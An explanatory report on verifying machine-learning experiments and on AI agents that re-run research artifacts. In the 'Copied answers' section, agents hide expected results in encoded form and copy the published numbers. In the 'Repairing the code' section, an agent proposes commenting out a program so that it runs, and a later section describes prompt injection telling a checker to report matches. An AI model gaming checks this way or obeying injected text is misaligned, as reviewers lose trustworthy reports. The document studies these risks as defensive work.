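Running both methods with the same seeds can help if a seed that is lucky for one tends to be lucky for the other. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives scores for three models, each fine-tuned with two seeds. Changing the seed raised all three scores by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while the models differed by at most 0.3 points under either seed. The same model came first both times. This is weak evidence that it is better, since a given model would come first twice one time in nine if all three were equally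 good. Comparing models fine-tuned with different seeds would have been even less informative.

A fixed percentage doesn't account for any of this. In their later study, Olszewski and colleagues accepted results within 10% of the published ones. Suppose a paper reports 94% for its method and 92% for the baseline. A re-run that gives 84.6% for the method is within 10% of 94%, so it would count as confirming the paper, even though it is well below the baseline's 92%. Their 2023 study used a 5% limit, which would still allow 89.3%. They took that limit from a study whose author wrote new code for each paper, and they acknowledge that it is generous for re-runs of the original code.

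Such limits are reasonable for a survey of hundreds of papers, which has to apply one rule to very different experiments, but they are a poor way to decide whether a particular claim holds. They can also be too strict, because two sound evaluations could differ by about 25 points given the standard deviation of 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues measured on the mathematics contest.

Keahey and colleagues use the term "reproducibility condition" for a statement of what would count as a successful re-run, and complain that authors often don't give one. For a machine-learning claim, the condition should include the standard deviation between seeds, the number of seeds, and the smallest gain that would still support the conclusion. Authors should write it before anyone re-runs the experiment, while neither side knows which tolerance would favor them.

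### What does a full re-run cost?

Training OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is an example of a large experiment. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $80,000.

Most of that paid for exact repetition. Donaghy and colleagues put the overhead at about five times the cost of ordinary training, but that figure excludes the hash of the model they computed at every step. With the hashes, their measured speeds imply a factor of 6.7. Ordinary training on the same data would have taken about 4,800 GPU-hours and cost $12,000.

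One example of a small experiment is training a 300-million-parameter model from *Pre-training under infinite compute* on 200 million tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data takes 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 15 minutes on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. A run of ten passes would take 2.5 GPU-hours and cost about $6.

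| | Small experiment | Large experiment, ordinary training | Large experiment, exactly repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 2.5 GPU-hours ($6) | 4,800 GPU-hours ($12,000) | 32,000 GPU-hours ($80,000) |
| Seven seeds for each of two methods | 35 GPU-hours ($88) | 67,000 GPU-hours ($168,000) | 448,000 GPU-hours ($1.1 million) |

Computing for the small experiment costs less than the reviewer's time. No volunteer committee could pay for all seven seeds of the large experiment, and few could pay for even one run. Liu and Sharma (2026) argue in *Training Witnesses* that this cost prevents machine learning from simply copying the artifact evaluation of systems conferences, and that whoever trains a model should therefore also produce the evidence.

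Many experiments lie between the two. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of computing on 298 code repositories, or about 34 hours each, even though they stopped all training after ten hours. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), a public effort to reproduce papers from a large machine-learning conference, offered participants only $20 of GPU credit. At $2.50 an hour, $20 would pay for three runs of the small experiment, too few to test a gain of 0.8 points.

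### Checking part of an experiment

The check that needs the least computing is to score the trained model again without retraining it. *Numbat* (2026), which describes a machine-learning system written from scratch, comes with the trained weights and a list of every setting. Anyone can load the weights into standard software and recalculate the published scores without the original system, which would probably reveal a mistake in the original scoring program.

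The tolerance can also be much narrower, because there is no variation from training. If the model generates text, Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging over several runs and reporting error bars, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run. But a new score can't show how the model came to perform well, and a model that has memorised the test questions will do well again. This check also needs the trained model, which only 17% of the artifacts in the 2023 study by Olszewski and colleagues included.

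A checker can re-run part of the training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through. Resuming at 90% takes a tenth of the compute of a full run, but the checker has to trust the first nine tenths. Re-running segments picked at random from the whole run is better, provided the author has saved enough checkpoints.

For OPEN-1B, Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint for every 100 training steps and a hash for every step. Judging by their measured speeds, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step. Checking a step just before the next checkpoint would take about 25 hours, because the GPU would have to repeat all the steps since the previous checkpoint. Repeating the entire run on one GPU would take around two and a half years, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

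Without exact arithmetic, a resumed run will only come close to the original, and someone could hide a small change within the tolerance allowed for a match. This matters most for deliberate tampering. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. An approximate match will often be enough to catch an honest mistake, such as a wrong learning rate.

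Scaled-down runs save even more. By the rule of thumb above, a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, costs about a hundredth as much. The large experiment would shrink to 48 GPU-hours, or $120, in ordinary training. But a method can help a small model and do nothing for a large one, or the reverse. The checker also needs something to compare the result with, so authors should run the small version themselves and report its score and variation. A re-run can then confirm the small result, but readers must still trust the authors that it carries over to the large model.

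### Random audits

A laboratory that has agents running hundreds of experiments could re-run a random sample in full. Suppose there are *N* runs, of which *k* are faulty, and a checker re-runs *n* of them. There are C(*N*, *n*) possible samples, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Of these, C(*N* − *k*, *n*) contain only sound runs. The probability that the sample includes at least one faulty run is therefore

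P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

If 10 of 200 runs are faulty, re-running 20 has a 66% chance of finding at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes 51 re-runs, about a quarter of the original computing cost. If all 51 come out clean, the laboratory can be 95% confident that fewer than ten runs are faulty, but it can't conclude that none are. If only one of the 200 were faulty, 51 re-runs would miss it about three times out of four.

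This calculation assumes that re-running a faulty experiment always exposes the fault. If it does so only with probability *d*, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

P ≈ 1 − (1 − *dn*/*N*)^*k*

With *d* = 0.5, the 20 re-runs succeed only 40% of the time, and reaching 95% takes 103 re-runs, more than half of all the runs. For faults that a re-run repeats, such as test data in the training set, *d* is zero and no number of re-runs will help. A laboratory worried about such faults would do better to spend some of the money on having people read the code.

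Audits also produce false alarms. A tolerance of 1.96 standard deviations rejects 5% of sound results, so an audit of 20 sound runs has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Widening the tolerance to 3 standard deviations reduces this chance to about 5%, but lets more real faults through. Since most results will be well within the tolerance, it makes more sense to keep the narrower limit and repeat any flagged experiment with more seeds before blaming anyone.

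Runs that support the main claim should be more likely to be selected. An agent may try dozens of settings and base its main claim on two of them. A checker could re-run those two every time and randomly sample from the rest.

The same approach works within a single training run. Liu and Sharma's system repeats a random 1% of the updates to a model while it trains and saves the results in a signed record that nobody can alter unnoticed. If an author tampers with *k* updates, the chance that the system repeats at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^*k*, which is 95% for 300 updates but 1% for a single update. To make small changes harder to hide, the system also records a compact summary of the model's parameters at every update.

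In Liu and Sharma's tests, this method caught nearly all attempts to slip in enough undeclared data to affect a model's behaviour. Training a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The author has to provide the extra time and memory, while outsiders only have to check the record. The practical version relies on a program that the author can run but supposedly can't imitate or alter, which is a strong assumption when the author, or an agent, fully controls the machine.

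### What the agent has to save

None of these checks will work unless the agent saves the right material during the experiment.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the code, and the data with its division into training and test sets | Any re-run |
| Every seed and the result of every run, including failed ones | Setting the tolerance and drawing a random sample |
| Package versions, type and number of GPUs, batch size and numerical precision | Telling a fault from a harmless difference in arithmetic |
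| The trained model and its raw outputs | Scoring the model again |
| Checkpoints, with the optimiser's state and the position in the training data | Resuming partway through |
| For a model behind a company's interface, its version, the full prompts, settings, dates and responses | Checking the scores after the model has changed or disappeared |

People easily forget to save the position in the training data. Donaghy and colleagues save the number of documents already used from each source, the state of the random number generator, and any text waiting for the next batch. Without this information, a resumed run would train on different examples and diverge from the original.

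Checkpoints are the most expensive item to store. Each one for OPEN-1B would take up about 19 gigabytes if it held the parameters and the optimiser's state in 32-bit precision, so the run's roughly 860 checkpoints would take up 16 to 17 terabytes. An agent running small experiments can keep everything, but for a large experiment the laboratory has to decide beforehand how finely it may want to check the run.

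Agents should save this material as they go, since they could easily omit or misremember something if they reconstructed it at the end. Hugging Face's guide for agents that reproduce papers requires them to set up a logbook first. The agent then logs its work as it proceeds and finishes with a bundle of everything needed to repeat it.

For a random audit, the list of runs must also be complete. If an agent deletes its failed runs, the checker can sample only from the successful ones. The checker should get the list from a log that the agent can't edit, and choose the sample only after the agent has handed in its results.

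## Can AI agents do the re-running?

Agents can already do much of a re-run if the artifact is well packaged, but they are less reliable at judging what the outcome means. Reviewers need the help because agents produce experiments much faster than volunteers can check them. At SC21's rate of about 25 hours per paper, one person would need more than a year and a half to check the 117 papers that three agents wrote for Zhang and colleagues. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* that manual review is becoming unsustainable as submissions grow.

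### Regenerating a paper's tables

*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent that takes a paper, one of its tables and a link to its artifact, and writes a script that regenerates the table. Anyone can read the script and run it without the agent, so they can check the result themselves.

Artisan replaces the digits in the table with question marks, so that the agent can see which numbers to produce but not what they should be. The agent then explores the artifact, installs what it needs and runs the experiments. When it submits a script, Artisan runs the script in a fresh container. If some numbers are wrong, Artisan returns the table with the numbers the agent got right filled in and the others still hidden. Once every number matches, a language model reads the script to check that it computes the results and doesn't just copy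 them.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, Artisan regenerated 44 of 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. A simpler agent using the same model regenerated 14. On average, each table took Artisan 48 minutes, including the time to run the experiments, and cost $0.45 in model queries. For 20 of the 44 tables, Artisan's script skipped the experiment and started from raw data that the authors had saved.

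The test conditions were favourable to Artisan. Baek and Pradel began with 114 badged papers and excluded 42 without a ready-made container, nine that relied on commercial or other restricted services, 19 that needed GPUs or other special hardware, and 21 that did not fit into eight hours of manual work. They also made sure a person could regenerate each remaining table. Artisan accepts only exact matches, so it can't handle results that change with the seed. Many agent-run machine-learning experiments would fall outside these limits.

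Even so, the work found 20 tables that did not match their artifacts, in 13 of the 23 papers. All 13 had the Reusable badge.

| Cause of the mismatch | Tables | Example: value in the paper | Value from the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public artifact differs from the one used for the paper | 9 | 100 | 68 |
| Mistake in copying numbers into the paper | 5 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| Wrong rounding | 4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
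| Error in the artifact's code or data | 2 | 1,701 | 1,543 |

The papers' authors confirmed 14 of the 16 mismatches that involved more than rounding. No badge rules out the most common cause, a public version of the code or data that did not produce the published numbers. An agent that compares every cell of a table can find such cases with little effort, whereas a volunteer with a few hours will probably check only the main claims. But a person still had to work out whether the paper or the artifact was wrong.

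### Recommending a badge

Wu and colleagues tried to automate the badge decision. The main obstacle was that ACM's criteria are vague, so they used interviews with 20 experienced people to draft a more detailed rubric, ArtifactGuide. Two of the researchers judged 24 artifacts with an early draft and agreed on the final badge for only 54% of them. They then clarified the rubric until its wording no longer caused disagreements.

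ArtifactGuide checks whether the artifact is available, then grades its documentation, installation, execution, support for the paper's claims and reusability. The reviewer has to run something, so saved results don't count as evidence. The rubric also has five levels of reviewer intervention, from running the artifact as documented to changing the algorithm, the metric or the way the code processes the data. An artifact that needs the highest level of intervention can't earn Functional or Reusable.

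The team's agent, ArtifactCopilot, works through the rubric in a fixed order and must submit its logs after each stage. A program and a language model confirm that the logs exist and support the stage's conclusions before the agent can continue. Fixed rules then turn the grades into a badge.

ArtifactCopilot recommended the same badge as human reviewers for 71% of 60 artifacts from recent software engineering conferences, at about 12.5 cents per run. Always recommending the most common outcome would have matched the reviewers for 35%. The reviewers were part of the ArtifactCopilot team and used the same rubric, so agreement with an ordinary committee could well be lower.

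The agent was cautious about recommending badges. When it recommended at least a Functional badge, it was right 98.6% of the time, but it missed 29% of the artifacts that deserved one. It was also inconsistent, giving only 32 of the 60 artifacts the same badge in all three runs. The rubric doesn't cover the Reproduced badge, so these figures don't measure how well an agent can judge whether a paper's numbers can be reproduced.

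Clear criteria seem to matter more than the agent's design. OpenAI's Codex agent, running on the same language model as ArtifactCopilot, matched the badge human evaluators gave for 39% of the artifacts when it had only ACM's definitions. It matched 68% when it had the rubric and ArtifactCopilot's instructions for each stage.

### Setting up security artifacts

In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2025) had the more modest aim of sparing reviewers the work of installing artifacts. They tested their toolkit on security papers whose artifacts Olszewski and colleagues had already tried by hand for the 2023 study.

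A small language model first reads the paper and the README and estimates whether the code will run. An agent then tries to install and run the code in a container. The reviewer gets either a working environment or a log of what went wrong. A separate component looks for common flaws in the paper's methods, such as testing only in a laboratory.

Heye and colleagues report that the screening and installation together classified 72% of 126 papers correctly. But the human team had been unable to run 74% of those artifacts, so labelling every artifact "does not run" would have been slightly more accurate. The agent set up nine of the 33 artifacts that people had been able to run. The screening set aside only six of 130 papers, and the human team had been able to run the artifacts for three of those six.

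The flaw detector was more than 90% accurate for seven kinds of flaw, but it was tested on only about 20 papers. The team used small models that are now well out of date (Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini), so the results, especially for installation, are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Assessing the text without running the code

*ARA* (Riehl, Marin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether a paper describes its experiments fully enough for someone to repeat them, but it never runs an artifact. The model turns the text into a diagram that leads from data sets through methods and experiments to figures and tables. It grades each element from 1 (information missing) to 4 (enough detail to rebuild it), and the system then checks whether each result connects back to a source. The final score is the geometric mean of a content score and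 a connection score, so a paper with 0.9 for content and 0.4 for connections gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Riehl and colleagues report that ARA was about 61% accurate against human assessments in three collections of papers. This seems to overstate the agreement. In one collection, where scores run from 1 to 4, ARA was off by 1.19 points on average. If 61% of its scores had been exactly right, the rest would have been off by slightly more than three points on average, but the largest possible error is three. Riehl and colleagues probably counted each of the four levels as a separate yes-or-no question, in which case random guessing would be 62.5% accurate.

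ARA also rated papers about one level higher than people who had tried to repeat the work did. That is not surprising, because many obstacles appear only when someone runs the code. A tool like this could remind authors to report a missing setting before they submit, but it does not replace a re-run.

### How well do the best agents do?

Agents do very well at re-running artifacts that are known to work. In the benchmark CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code, data and README, runs the code and answers questions about the results. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues found in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) that 20 of the benchmark's 45 hardest tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file already in the artifact. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, still scored 100%. Agents also did well on 19 tasks from other fields,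 mainly engineering and physics.

The software around a model can affect the results as much as the model itself. GPT-5.4 completed 95% of the 39 tasks with one set of tools and 51% with another.

A checker has to recognise results that don't hold up. A perfect score on CORE-Bench doesn't show that an agent can do this, because the benchmark draws on projects that were already reproducible, as *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out. *DeployBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can install research software, also leaves out artifacts found to be clearly broken or unreproducible.

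Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closer to a real check in *RECLAIM*. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, whether or not anyone had reproduced them before. For each paper, they chose the reported experiment that needed the least compute but still supported the central claim. Before any agent started, they set a GPU budget and defined what result would count as success.

| What the authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
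|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 33% | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | 44% | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| No code, but the data are public | 13% | 5 of 33 (15%) |

The remaining papers had no experiments or depended on something that outsiders couldn't get. None of the four agents used a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best agents available would probably do better. Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so a shortage of computing was not the main problem. The most common mistake was writing the code for a method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers.

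The last row of the table measures replication, as does PaperBench, which uses 20 papers from ICML 2024. Baek and Pradel cite a top score of 21% from the original PaperBench study, below the human baseline, but that result is from 2025 and agents have improved a great deal since.

A failed re-run is stronger evidence of a fault when the agent usually succeeds in reproducing sound work. Suppose 90 of 100 experiments are sound, and the agent never reproduces a faulty one. If it reproduces 41% of the sound ones, it will report about 63 failures, and about 53 of those experiments will be sound. If it reproduces 95% of them, it will report about 15 failures, and ten of those experiments will be faulty. A failure would then be a good reason for a person to investigate. With the weaker agent, a failure would be little evidence of a fault, though a successful re-run would still be useful evidence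 that the experiment is sound.

### Copied answers

An agent can match the published number without computing it. During the development of Artisan, an agent that could see the expected table stored it in encoded form so that the numbers would not appear openly in its script. Hiding the digits from the agent did not fully stop the copying. When Baek and Pradel switched off the model that inspects the scripts, the number of tables with copied results rose from two to 21.

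They looked at 30 such scripts. Most took the numbers from saved results in the artifact or from the paper's PDF. Three agents worked out the values from the surrounding text, and one downloaded an early version of the paper.

The inspecting model missed three of the 30 copies and wrongly rejected two of 60 sound scripts. It also labelled 11 of 30 scripts as full re-runs when they started from saved data, so readers of such a report would think someone had repeated the whole experiment.

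In RECLAIM, the agents can see the target number, so a separate language model checks afterwards whether they copied it. The model traces every reported number to the run that produced it and, if the logs are inconclusive, recalculates it from the saved outputs. A number copied from the paper scores zero. The model's verdicts agreed fairly well with those of three human graders (an F1 score of 0.82).

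Conferences could make copying harder by removing saved results and cutting off internet access before the final run. This would not work for re-runs that must start from saved data or call a commercial model, so someone would still have to read the scripts for those re-runs.

### Repairing the code until it agrees

A conference can't simply forbid repairs, because many artifacts need them. In one of Artisan's tasks, the paper reported p-values corrected for multiple comparisons, but its code saved the uncorrected ones. The agent submitted those, learned that they didn't match, and added the correction. The repair was legitimate because the paper reports corrected values. But the same feedback could lead an agent to make an unjustified change that happens to produce the published numbers.

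An agent's repairs can also defeat the purpose of a run. While Heye and colleagues were developing their toolkit, the agent proposed commenting out an entire program so that it would run without errors, though it would then have computed nothing. They changed the instructions to prevent this, but checking that the program produces meaningful output would be safer.

ArtifactCopilot's log of interventions is the best safeguard among these systems. The agent has to record each repair and its likely effect when making the repair, so it can't understate a change after seeing that the run succeeded. A script checks each entry, and the reviewer gets the full list.

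For agent-run experiments, the checker could go further and hide the expected result until the agent has submitted its own. The agent could still fix a missing package or a wrong path, but it couldn't adjust the code to match the expected result. The checker would then test whether the two results agree within a tolerance set beforehand. Artisan's feedback on which numbers are right is useful for writing a script, but it reveals too much for an independent check.

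### Should the checker be a different model?

If the same model runs and checks an experiment, it may make the same mistake twice. An agent that split the data after adding mirror images may miss that error when it reviews the code. None of these studies measured how often this happens.

The choice of model matters less for running code than for evaluating the run. A script that produces 88% will do so whichever agent starts it, but models can differ a lot over whether a repair was acceptable or an output supports a claim. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a system whose AI-written papers one model judged comparable to human work 14% of the time and another model 82% of the time.

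In RECLAIM, the auditing model came from a different developer than any of the agents. In Artisan's most successful set-up, GPT-5.1 wrote the scripts and a smaller model, also from OpenAI, inspected them. A conference could require the checker to use another developer's model if authors declare which model ran the experiment. Even then, models from different companies may have learned the same bad practices from the same public code.

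A replication by another agent would be more independent than a re-run. But agents rarely succeed at replication, judging by their 15% success rate in RECLAIM, and a failure would usually leave us unsure whether the original program or the new one was wrong.

### Running someone else's code

Re-running an experiment means executing a stranger's program, and artifact evaluation doesn't check whether the program is safe. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Rani and Rossow (2026) used automatic tools to scan 1,388 artifacts from four leading security conferences. The tools produced 132,431 warnings, and Rani and Rossow examined 250 of them, covering the 50 most common types.

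| Outcome | Warnings |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 138 |
| Unsafe practice, but no known way for an attacker to use it | 102 |
| Plausible way for an attacker to use it | 10 |

In one of the ten cases, a program caches its work in Python's "pickle" format, which can contain commands as well as data. The program loads the cache file before checking whether it is the right one. Research groups often share the benchmark files that the program reads, so an attacker could publish a benchmark with a malicious cache file. Anyone who used the two together would run the attacker's commands.

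Rani and Rossow chose common types of warning, so their sample can't be used to estimate the share of all artifacts that are dangerous. They also studied honest artifacts that outsiders might exploit, whereas a checker has to consider that the author, or the author's agent, might deliberately attack the checker.

An AI checker is also vulnerable to prompt injection. A README or code comment could tell the agent, for example, to report that all results matched. Heye and colleagues consider this a minor risk because their agent works in a container, an expert looks at the results, and researchers who did this would face penalties. The container protects the computer but doesn't stop the agent from writing a false report, so catching one depends on how carefully the expert looks. A script that the expert can rerun, like Artisan's, is more useful here than a written verdict.

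Rani and Rossow propose using an agent to sort the warnings. Their tool, SAFE, can read an artifact's files but not change them, and it judges whether an attacker could reach the unsafe code. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, it sorted the 250 warnings into real concerns and false alarms with 94.4% accuracy. A conference would still be wise to run every artifact in an isolated environment without passwords or access to other machines. Most machine-learning artifacts need GPUs, and Heye and colleagues warn that giving a container access to them can create additional risks.

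### What is left for people to decide?

These systems are mostly meant to assist reviewers. Wu and colleagues found that most of the remaining disagreements between agents and people came up after the artifact was running. They concerned whether an output was close enough to a claim in the paper to support it, and whether a demonstration counted as real reuse. Someone also has to choose which claims to check and find out who is at fault when the numbers differ.

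An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts people should check. Nadgir and colleagues asked five agents how confident they were after each CORE-Bench task. The agents had succeeded 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%, and their ratings distinguished right results from wrong ones no better than chance. Organisers would do better to have people check cases where repeated runs disagree, where the agent changed the code, or where a failure affects the main claim.

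Human reviewers may also trust an agent too readily. Wu and colleagues gave ArtifactCopilot's reports to experienced researchers, who reached the same decision as the report in 15 of 16 reviews. The team interprets this as evidence that the reports were consistent with human judgement. But the agent had matched the agreed human badges only 71% of the time in the larger test, so some of the researchers may have followed the report, though the sample is too small to tell.

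People reproduce results faster when they work with an agent. In a small randomised study by Nadgir and colleagues, people tried to reproduce results from 20 machine-learning and social science papers, and those with an agent took less than half as long as those without. The real saving is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without an agent were still unfinished at the three-hour limit.

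There is little evidence yet from real artifact evaluation. Artisan, ArtifactCopilot and the security toolkit were all tested on artifacts from already published papers. In January 2026 Stoica proposed placing an AI agent between authors and human reviewers to deal with installation problems. Stoica chaired the artifact evaluation at CAIS that spring, and its call asked for human reviewers and did not mention agents.

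The public effort to reproduce ICML 2026 papers is the closest example of real use, although it awards no badges. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, its organisers told the AI judge not to trust the agents' self-assessments. They also rechecked every case in which an agent claimed to have refuted a paper, which is sensible because a false accusation can damage someone's reputation.

Heye and colleagues suggest a "shadow" evaluation as the next step, with the tools running alongside a conference's usual committee. If the committee made its decisions without seeing the agents' reports, the organisers could count how many problems each side missed. They could also plant known faults in some artifacts, such as a changed result or a leaked test set, to measure how often an agent approves work that it should question.
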